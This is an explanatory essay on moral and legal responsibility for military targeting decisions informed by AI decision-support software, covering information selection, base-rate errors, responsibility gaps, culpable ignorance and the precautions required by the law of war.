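# Responsibility and accountability for military and security decisions based on AI-selected information

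## How AI-selected information reaches an officer

A decision-support system is software that informs a human decision by filtering, ranking, summarising or recommending, but does not carry out the decision. Armed forces use such systems to find targets and plan attacks, intelligence agencies to sift communications, and police forces to search for suspects. The person who decides works from what the software has passed on. If the decision turns out badly, and a missile hits a family home or the police arrest the wrong person, someone should answer for it, and who that is depends a good deal on what information the decision-maker could see.

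*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that militaries have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, at first as intricate decision trees. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. They also take in far more kinds of material, from radar and drone video to phone calls and social-media posts.

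### Support systems and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts these weapons with decision support systems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Autonomous weapons also operate only during a mission. Support systems can contribute from the first list of possible targets to the assessment of damage afterwards.

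The same equipment can fall on either side of this line. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires on its own. Rules still tend to follow the distinction. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, notes that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

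A human decision at the end of the process justifies the lighter treatment, but that decision may amount to little. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must authorise each use of force, can be a formality if nobody has considered how working with the machine will influence that person's behaviour. Most of that influence occurs well before authorisation.

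### The decision chain

Suppose a drone films a lorry parked beside a warehouse. Several people and programs will handle that footage before a commander approves an attack on the warehouse. The formal steps below come mainly from *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine. National practice varies, and the steps overlap in a fast-moving operation.

At the collection stage, intelligence staff decide where to send drones and which communications to intercept. Software can alert them when a preset condition occurs, such as a vehicle entering a marked area. Software is used at later stages mainly because there is so much material. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

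At the detection stage, a computer-vision model trained to recognise objects in images draws a box around a lorry and labels it. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. Perhaps no one will ever watch the hours of video in which the model marked nothing.

*Fusion.* Software then links the lorry to other records of the same place, perhaps a phone signal, an intercepted call and an old report about the warehouse. In 2024, the US military's Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in one command. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven programme, told an interviewer that people had previously spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Fusion saves much of that time, but an analyst who no longer assembles the records by hand has fewer chances to notice that one of them is two years old.

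*Ranking.* Software can then score the warehouse and other candidate sites and put them in order, while targeting staff set priorities based on the commander's objectives.

The officer sees the results on a map, in an alert or in a written brief that a language model may have drafted. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how a US Army corps developed its targeting software, Probasco (2024) notes that the system can restrict data and change the display according to a user's role or clearance. There are good security reasons for this, but it also means that an analyst, a lawyer and a commander discussing the same warehouse may see different information.

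Target nomination means proposing a person, object or place for attack, before anyone has approved it. Software can generate such proposals. Under the NATO procedure, a proposed target goes on a candidate list while intelligence staff establish its identity, location, function and significance, and check the quality of the evidence. A validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate, then decides whether the target fits the commander's aims and the law, and whether the sources are credible. A validated target can go forward for nomination, but nobody has yet ordered an attack on it.

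A legal adviser sits with the board and should take part from the beginning, with the power to ask for more intelligence. Some software is said to help with legal advice too. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel at which Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that an algorithm's output is only ever a technical proxy that supports a legal judgement. For example, detecting the shape of a tank does not settle whether attacking it at that moment is lawful.

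The commander approves a prioritised list, which then has the force of an order to subordinate units. In the United States, the most sensitive targets go to the President or the Secretary of Defense for approval, under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018). Software can send the request up the chain of command and compare available aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike. In a March 2026 post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI could cut processes that take hours or days to seconds.

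Cooper's statement could be true even if humans contribute very little at the last step. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. Commanders have always depended on that work, but software now makes many of the small choices about what information to keep, and perhaps nobody has looked at them individually.

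### Filtering, ranking, summarising, recommending

Information selection is the filtering, ranking, summarising and recommending that determine what a decision-maker sees, in what order and with what emphasis. A single product often combines all four, but they mislead in different ways, so a check that catches one kind of error can miss another.

A filter set to pass on vehicles from a drone's video will show an officer a lorry but remove the footage of children crossing the yard. The officer cannot tell from the screen whether the drone recorded no children or the software removed them. Asking for more detail about the lorry does not help, because the missing footage concerns something else.

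Officers can still open material that software ranks low, but they are unlikely to look at much of it. Blanchard and Bruun note that software for prioritising targets influences which ones the user sees and concentrates on. A numbered list also doesn't show how far apart its entries are or how strong they are. The first and second may be almost equal, or every candidate may be weak. A score reduces the evidence behind it to a single number, and that evidence may itself be incomplete. Phone records can show that a man often calls a suspected fighter without showing that he is the fighter's brother-in-law. Bode makes the general point that the outputs of these systems lack the context people usually need to understand human behaviour.

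A summary replaces its source with a shorter text, which can read well but lack important information. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 disaster reports that language models had written from social-media posts with 121 reports from humanitarian organisations. For one cyclone, an AI grader gave the best group of machine reports 0.827 out of 1 for coverage of the expected topics, almost the same as the 0.821 it gave the human reports. Yet across three disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0 per cent of the official figures published on the same day. Most of those figures had never appeared in the posts. The machine reports also gave their date, source and issuing authority less often than the human reports did. These percentages come from disaster relief and should not be applied to a military headquarters, but the same problem can arise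 there. A summary cannot contain information that was missing from its feed, and readers cannot tell from a complete set of headings that anything is missing.

AI summaries can also leave out caveats. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis, reviews earlier findings that language models' summaries of scientific studies often overgeneralise a study's conclusions and omit details that limit its scope. In intelligence work, such a detail may be the word "possibly" or the date someone last checked a building.

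Recommending goes furthest because it offers an action, but it hides the alternatives and how they were weighed. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on the panel that Woodcock summarised, described two possible designs, one that presents the action with the highest score and another that lays out several actions with the arguments for and against each. The second gives the user more information for judging the choice but takes longer to read. Even a correct recommendation can be too narrow. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants as people whom the law permits soldiers to attack, yet miss morally important facts that bear on whether soldiers should attack them.

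Psychologists have long studied a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. According to research that Bode cites, stress and time pressure make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested for it in a target-identification task with West Point cadets and members of the public. In automation bias, a person has the contradicting information but gives it too little weight, whereas information selection can remove that information altogether. An alert and sceptical officer would then make the same mistake, and training against automation bias would not prevent it.

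### A flagged list

Selection can hide from an officer how many of the people a system flags as fighters are civilians. In an invented example, an area has 100,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are fighters. A system examines everyone's records, correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 900 fighters and 990 civilians, so more than half of the people it flags are civilians.

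| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The system has classified 99 per cent of the civilians and 98.9 per cent of all inhabitants correctly. But 52 per cent of the names on its list are wrong, because 990 of the 1,890 belong to civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians puts more names on the list than a high success rate among fighters. Statisticians call ignoring such proportions the base-rate fallacy.

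The share of wrong names on the list depends on how many of the inhabitants are fighters. If 10,000 were fighters, the same system with the same error rates would flag 9,000 fighters and 900 civilians, and only 9 per cent of the list would be wrong. An officer who knows that the software is "99 per cent accurate" therefore does not know how far to trust a name on the list. The officer also needs an estimate of how many fighters there are, which is often among the things intelligence staff are trying to find out. Human review can still leave many errors in the list. In the original case, a reviewer who removed half of the wrongly flagged civilians and kept every fighter would still pass on 495 civilians, more than a third of the remaining names.

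Real systems have scored whole populations this way. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a US National Security Agency programme, Skynet, that reportedly analysed phone records from Pakistan and scored people to find couriers for terrorist organisations. They add that such scores were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

### Responsibility, control and knowledge

An officer's order to attack one of the 990 raises several different questions, which everyday language describes in the same words. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, notes that scholars still dispute the definitions. Three definitions are enough to distinguish the questions. *Responsibility* belongs to the person or body whom others can rightly blame or hold liable for a decision and its results. *Liability* is the legal part of responsibility,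 under which the law exposes someone to punishment or obliges them to pay. *Accountability* is a practical arrangement in which someone must explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences.

Responsibility and accountability can exist separately. A government may owe compensation for a strike in which no individual was at fault. An officer may deserve blame but never be questioned, because the records are secret or nobody kept any. NATO places responsibility for targeting on commanders and also requires formal records of the decision and the advice behind it. Without such records, outsiders would have little basis for judging the decision. Some philosophers fear a more basic failure, a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to a serious wrong and no person can fairly be blamed.

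Whether such gaps exist depends on what blame requires. Most accounts name two conditions, control and knowledge, which go back to Aristotle. Control means that the person was able to act otherwise. Knowledge means that the person understood what he or she was doing, or was at fault for not understanding it. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, includes both in her description of human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects, to decide, and to act on the decision.

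An autonomous weapon can weaken human control because it picks the particular target after the human has stepped back. An officer using a support system keeps control in the ordinary sense that he can refuse, wait, or send another drone, though he has less freedom to do so as the pace rises. Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope for units that can make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Shared equally among twenty people, that leaves 72 seconds per decision. But even an officer with all day to decide can only weigh the information that has reached him, so information selection mainly affects what he knows.

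An officer's ignorance does not always excuse him. NATO's standard is that those who carry out an attack rely on the facts available to them and on those "that they should reasonably have obtained". In the warehouse case, the question is whether the officer should have asked for the unfiltered video, which depends on whether he knew there was a filter and what it was set to pass. An officer may lack knowledge of the target or of the system, and not knowing about the system makes gaps in his knowledge of the target hard to detect. Other people may have the missing knowledge but be unable to use it. The engineer who set the filter knows what it discards but has never heard of the warehouse, and the analyst who confirmed the label on the lorry may not know that anyone is planning an attack.

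## Moral arguments about who is to blame

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building that targeting software lists as an ammunition store. It used to be one, but a clinic moved in three weeks ago, and the strike kills patients and nurses. How much blame the officer deserves, and who else deserves some, depends on why he did not know about the clinic. Four variants of the case keep everything else the same:

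- In variant A, a report about the clinic was on the officer's screen, and he did not read it.
- In variant B, the software ranked the report 40th of 45 items. The officer had ten minutes and needed about 20 seconds for each item, so he reached only the 30th.
- In variant C, the report was in the army medical service's database, which the software did not search.
- In variant D, the software showed 95 per cent confidence that the building was an ammunition store, though it is right about such sites only 70 per cent of the time. An officer who trusted the figure would expect 5 mistakes in 100 such sites, when the real number is 30.

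### The officer who approved the strike

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler defends the traditional military answer, under which the officer is responsible in all four variants. The argument has three premises: responsibility follows authority, the officer had the authority to approve or refuse the strike, and a commander who delegates part of the work, whether to a subordinate or to software, remains responsible for it.

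Filler takes as a model the US Navy's rule that a captain is responsible for her ship even when she is not on the bridge. If negligence causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin, she loses her command. Filler argues that software doesn't change this responsibility, since it has no more intentions than a rifle does, and that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is morally the same as ordering fire on an unverified report.

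This seems harsh in variant C. Nothing on the officer's screen could have told him about the clinic, so it would be unfair to blame him as we would an officer who knew about the patients. A defender can reply that answering for a disaster is different from being guilty of it. The navy can remove the sleeping captain without thinking her a bad person, and the officer may likewise have to explain the strike and give up his post. Filler also demands that commanders know their tools. Someone who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to let it shape lethal decisions. In variant C, the officer could have asked which databases the software searched, and in variant D, he could have asked how often it was right about buildings like this one.

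That second reply works only if somebody could have answered the officer's questions. If the supplier keeps its test results secret, or nobody ran the tests, the officer must either refuse the software or use it without knowing its faults, and a junior officer may not be free to refuse. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) also holds the human user ultimately responsible, but treats the user's ability to understand the system's results as a prerequisite. It gives the engineers some of the responsibility too. Filler does the same, while leaving final responsibility with the commander.

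### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that there can be a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame. Oimann and Salatino (2025), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, trace the term to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The operator gains control by learning from the manual what to expect. But no manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. Since responsibility requires knowledge and control, Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control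 to be responsible.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible. The programmers built the aircraft to make its own choices and may have warned the buyers that it could choose badly. The commander sent it into battle but did not control its choice of target. The aircraft cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed.

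Both arguments concern machines that act on their own, whereas a person approved the strike on the clinic. Matthias discusses human approval only in a footnote to his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He writes that an expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but that the program is meant for places without one. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his problem in the short to medium term, but adds that a version of the problem returns when a fighter pilot relies on software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marking is wrong.

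The argument applies to advice only in a weaker form. The officer in the clinic case lacks knowledge, whereas Sparrow's commander lacks control, and commanders bombed the wrong buildings because of bad intelligence long before they used software. Advice creates a gap only if it is also true that nobody could reasonably have known the advice was wrong or unreliable.

This is not true in any of the four variants. In variant A, the report was on the screen. In variant B, perhaps nobody could have predicted that a learned ranking would put this report 40th, but anyone could have predicted that an officer with ten minutes would not get to the 40th item. The failure in variant C need not involve machine learning, since somebody decided which databases to search or forgot to ask. In variant D, a test on 200 similar buildings would have revealed about 60 mistakes.

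A responsibility gap could still open if the army had tested the software properly, the officer had read everything, and the software then made a rare mistake. This might just be an accident, and Matthias himself notes that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society blames no one and shares the cost. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person. But software that nominates 5,000 buildings and is wrong about 1 per cent of them will nominate 50 wrong ones. A general who knows the error rate can foresee roughly that number, though not which buildings they will be, and can be held responsible for deciding to accept it.

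Other critics deny that there is a responsibility gap even for autonomous weapons. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), humans remain in control because someone chose to start the machine, and nothing would have happened otherwise. This argument applies even better to an officer who approves a particular strike, but it shows only that he chose to act, not that he is to blame for what he could not have known. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would guarantee that someone answers for the strike on the clinic. It is less clear that this person would deserve the blame, because promising to take the blame does not make anyone guilty. However, a general who had accepted responsibility in this way might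 question the software more closely.

Finding someone to blame may also leave other gaps in responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises a distinction by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci between four kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed. In the moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent it. After the strike in variant C, an inquiry might find a culpable manager and also find that it was nobody's job to check whether the software had the clinics' locations.

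### Blame for not knowing

Devitt, an Australian researcher on military AI, writes in a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm that badly informed people are not to blame unless their own actions kept them from being properly informed. Philosophers call ignorance that is a person's own fault "culpable ignorance". For example, an officer who skips the briefing on a new system is to blame for not knowing its faults.

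The argument traces blame back from the strike to an earlier choice. It requires that the choice led to the ignorance, that the person making it could have foreseen this, and that there was a reasonable alternative. The person who made the choice need not be the one who ended up ignorant. An official who accepts a tool untested leaves other people in the dark. Devitt's account covers this too, with the help of a standard distinction. A reckless person foresees the harm and does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent person never considers that harm is likely. (Criminal law has its own tests for both.)

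| Variant | Choice that led to the ignorance | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| A: report unread on screen | Approving the strike without opening the report | The officer |
| B: report ranked 40th | Setting the ranking and the ten-minute limit, or cutting the staff who used to read the whole list | The software's designers, the commander who set the pace, whoever cut the staff |
| C: database not searched | Putting the software into use without the medical records, or not telling its users they were missing | The managers who chose the data sources and those who approved the software for use |
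| D: false confidence | Accepting the confidence figures without testing them on such sites | Procurement and testing officials, and the supplier if it knew |

The officer may bear some of the blame in the last three variants. In variant B he knew that he had read only 30 of the 45 items. Reading them all would have taken 15 minutes, so if the strike could have waited another five minutes, he should have waited. If the enemy was about to move the ammunition, or the officer believed it was, he has a better excuse. Whoever cut the staff is then more to blame, because a second reader would have finished the list in time. In variants C and D it matters whether anyone had told the officer about the missing database or the 70 per cent.

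Tracing blame to an earlier choice is difficult because people usually make that choice in ignorance too. The official who cut the staff may have believed the supplier's claim that the software made them unnecessary, and the supplier may have believed its own tests. Tracing could continue back until it reaches someone who did nothing wrong. A sensible reply is to stop at the first person who had a warning or whose job it was to ask. An official who approves targeting software has a duty to find out how often it is wrong, and fails in that duty by taking the supplier's word. If there is no such person in the chain, either the deaths were an accident or there is a real responsibility gap.

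Luck makes it harder to judge who is to blame. Two officials may accept the same untested software, knowing the same things, but only one works for an army that goes on to bomb a clinic. It seems fairer to judge both by the risk they took than by the outcome, and an inspector could assess that risk before anyone dies.

### Advice too clever to follow

In the cases discussed so far, the software was wrong. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, considers advice that a commander cannot understand but that may be better than her own judgement. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game shocked expert commentators. The program estimated that a human player would have made the move one time in 10,000. Later commentary suggested that the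 move had won AlphaGo the game.

Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects it from military software too. For example, a system might recommend sending a tank into streets where a commander would normally send infantry. The commander cannot judge the plan on its merits, because it is a bad plan by the accepted principles of her profession. She can only ask how reliable the system's advice is in general.

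Simpson argues that the people who developed, bought and approved a system are mainly responsible for establishing that it is reliable, not the commander who uses it. If she follows its instructions for use and the result is bad, they chiefly bear the responsibility. He thinks this also holds when the system's advice is unsurprising. In his view, once the military has authorised a system, commanders deserve neither blame nor praise for following its advice. Having a human "in the loop" therefore does not guarantee that the human is to blame.

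Simpson says that someone is always responsible, but that there may be nobody to blame if the expected benefits of using the system justified the risk to innocent people. Elsewhere, he has argued that autonomous weapons must put civilians at less risk than an army without such weapons would, and that the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

The argument fits variant D best of the four, since those who approved the software should have checked its confidence figures. It hardly helps the officer in variant A, who had a plain report in front of him. A drone or a telephone call might settle whether a building is a clinic, but often the only way to check a surprising battle plan is to try it.

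A good overall record can also hide a poor record on surprising advice. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 surprising. If 855 of the ordinary ones and 50 of the surprising ones are right, the system is right 90.5 per cent of the time. A commander who knows only that figure will trust surprising advice that is wrong half the time. Simpson could answer that the people who authorise the system should measure the two kinds separately, which would be another reason to put the responsibility on them. But he admits that exercises cannot fully test such a system, because a real enemy adapts. The commander may be the first to see that the advice has stopped working, so she still has a duty to watch for this and report it.

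Simpson considers an objection from medicine, that patients may reasonably want a treatment they understand even if an opaque program would choose a better one. He replies that patients can accept extra risk for themselves, but commanders may not put their soldiers at extra risk to get an explanation. He concludes that if the military knows the software's plans work better, commanders have a duty to follow them. This answers the objection for soldiers, who agreed to follow orders when they joined. But the patients in the clinic that was hit agreed to nothing, and without an explanation their families could hardly judge whether the strike was justified. Filler concludes nearly the opposite, that it is wrong to use a system that nobody can reliably understand in the situation at hand, and that a simpler one may be ethically better. Both writers still place much of the responsibility on decisions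 made well before the strike.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, likens people blamed for the failure of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, points out in a summary that the moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

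*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, retells one of Elish's cases. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots got most of the blame. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, so only human error was left to blame. In Variant D, the officer could get most of the blame for the same reason, because the software worked as it did on the day the army accepted it and the records show the officer pressing "approve".

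An officer is especially exposed to blame if he has too little time or information for the decision. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that such a person was never in control and becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design. Simpson imagines an extreme case in which a ship's gun must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She has five milliseconds per target. Simpson calls this arrangement exploitative and says a military might like it because it could hold the operator liable for mistakes and avoid blame itself.

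Poor records make this kind of scapegoating easier. If the log shows only that the report was somewhere in the system and that the officer approved the strike, an investigator cannot tell variant B from variant A. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs that also show what the operator could see at the time.

The idea of a moral crumple zone could become an excuse for careless operators, but a person can be in one and still be at fault, as Devitt shows with a road accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The driver was on her phone. The software had repeatedly changed how it classified Herzberg and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had made the car's safety settings less sensitive, and a year earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Only the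 driver was held criminally liable. Devitt accepts that the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road. But people cannot pay attention for hours to a system that rarely requires them to act. Researchers have known this since the Second World War, when British radar operators missed more and more signals as their watches wore on.

This complicates variant A. If 44 of the 45 items on a typical screen were false alarms, and the officer was alone on a night shift that two people used to share, his superiors could have predicted that he would fail to read the report, though he is still responsible for that failure.

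Militaries tend to blame atrocities on a few "bad apples", who kill civilians on purpose, or on "mad apples", whom the war has left unable to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good personnel whom the military has put in an impossible position. They may take the blame unfairly or suffer lasting distress over what they did. In Devitt's account, a person deserves blame only if they know the situation, are able to act, and are free to decide. A badly designed system can remove any of these conditions while the order is still issued in the person's name.

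Uncertainty about who is responsible for military decisions predates AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined personnel including a general, the aircrew and a Special Forces team on the ground. MSF asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and, according to an account that Devitt cites, never got an answer.

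This account could let almost anyone claim to be cooked, since everyone works within some system. Devitt's conditions limit that claim, because an officer who had the report, the time to read it and the freedom to refuse meets all of them. She also expects personnel to watch for situations that leave people cooked and to blow the whistle. An officer who has watched the software fail for months and kept quiet has a weaker excuse than one on his first day.

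### Shared blame and the institution

If the designers, the commander and the procurement officials all contributed, perhaps they all share the blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war. People make morally important choices throughout, so there is no single moral decision-maker. Under the argument for shared blame, each person is also responsible for his or her own faulty contribution, regardless of who acted last.

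Dividing a decision among many people can obscure who is to blame for it. Filler describes how software breaks a lethal decision into small tasks, such as labelling data or setting a threshold, so that each participant feels like a technician. But one person's blame does not shrink because others share it. A manager who knowingly left the medical database out is fully to blame for that, even if the officer also knew about it. Shared responsibility does require a record of who decided what, because otherwise people can say "everyone was responsible" to end an inquiry without holding anyone to account.

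Blame is harder to assign when everyone acted reasonably and the result was still bad. Suppose a three-member board must decide whether to accept targeting software, and its rules require the software to pass three tests.

| Board member | Accurate enough? | Searches the right databases? | Enough staff to check it? | Would accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
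| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each test separately, the software passes all three by two votes to one and the board accepts it, even though every member thinks it should have failed. The decision can therefore be attributed to the board in a way that it can't be attributed to any individual member.

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that some organisations are moral agents, so they can have duties and deserve blame in their own right. To qualify, an organisation needs an identity that goes beyond that of its members and lasts over time, a way of making decisions and reflecting on them, the means to carry them out, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states qualify, and an army plausibly does too. An army can also prevent harms that no single member could. In variant C, the army's doctors knew about the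 clinic and its targeteers knew about the strike. Perhaps nobody knew about both, but the army had the information and the means to connect the two databases.

Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Erskine replies that moral agency depends on the ability to deliberate, reflect and act, not on feelings. Organisations can study what they did and change their rules. Present-day machines do not qualify as moral agents because they cannot reflect on the goals people gave them and choose different ones. Blaming the software for what happened to the clinic would therefore put responsibility in the wrong place.

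Punishing an institution is more awkward, because sanctions on a state can hurt citizens who did nothing wrong, and a large fine on an army may come out of the training budget. Blaming the institution could also be a convenient way to avoid blaming any individual. Erskine answers that individuals remain responsible for their own contributions. The board members should have noticed that their voting rule had produced a result none of them wanted, and any of them could have said so.

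Devitt treats both individuals and military organisations as responsible, drawing on the political scientist Neta Crawford's argument that many civilian deaths which armies describe as accidents result from the armies' own rules, procedures and training. If the same kind of mistake keeps happening under different officers, replacing the officer will not stop it.

### Support that helps people choose well

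AI can also prevent such mistakes. Devitt cites a study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, of more than 2,000 incidents in which military action harmed civilians. The study identified four uses of AI that might have helped: warning that civilians have entered an area, detecting that a scene has changed since the last estimate of likely harm, detecting that a force is tracking the wrong vehicle or place, and recognising protected symbols such as a red cross. Detecting changes to the scene and recognising protected symbols might have saved the clinic.

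Refusing help from AI can also be wrong. Filler argues that a commander who avoids a more precise system merely to keep his conscience clean accepts deaths he could have prevented. An army that turned down, without good reason, software for recognising hospitals also made an earlier choice that left its officer ignorant.

Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, warns that over-reliance on decision-support systems can weaken people's moral agency, but argues that designers could build the systems to support ethical judgement, with override mechanisms and training suited to the situation. A longer-term fear is "moral deskilling", in which people who leave hard choices to software lose the ability to make them.

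Both hopes and fears about decision-support software assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested this with 81 Australian officer cadets. Each watched 12 short films and decided whether to shoot a stranger, who might be holding a rifle or a camera. Some films had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, and the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves. An officer looking at a list of buildings has much less to check the software against and may well rely on it more.

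A stronger kind of help would be software that locks the "approve" button whenever any army database lists a clinic at the address, which would have stopped the strike in variants A, B and C. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates, since restricting people's options can make a system safer but also weakens their control and therefore their responsibility, which was the reason for having a human there. After a year of such locks, an officer might assume that an unlocked button means someone has already checked.

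## What the law of war requires before an attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits what armed forces may attack and how. It overlaps with the moral arguments about culpable ignorance because it requires people to find things out before they use force. The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

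### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The building in the clinic case met this test a month before the strike but no longer met it on the day. A database entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it therefore does not show that the building is still a lawful target.

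The duty to take precautions in attack means doing everything feasible to verify a target and to limit harm to civilians. Article 57 places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff who prepare a target as well as the officer who approves it. They must choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software that ranks targets by military value alone could rank that target so low that nobody considers it.

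Proportionality prohibits an attack on a military objective if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A clinic with no military use is not a military objective, so no advantage could justify attacking it. The main legal question is whether the attackers did enough to find out what it was. If the ammunition were still there and the clinic were next door, the lawfulness of the attack would depend on proportionality.

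Article 58 also requires defenders to avoid, as far as feasible, putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. If they violate this duty, the attacker must still take precautions.

### Which states the rules bind

The Protocol had 175 parties in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Many of its rules still bind these states as customary law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) examines a strike on an Iranian school during the United States and Israel's war with Iran. Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, concludes that the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects and the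 duty to take constant care bind all three countries.

The United States accepts the rule on precautions as customary law, as Akshaya Kumar of Human Rights Watch notes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026). The rule also applies in civil wars, according to a 2019 post that its author wrote in a personal capacity for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog.

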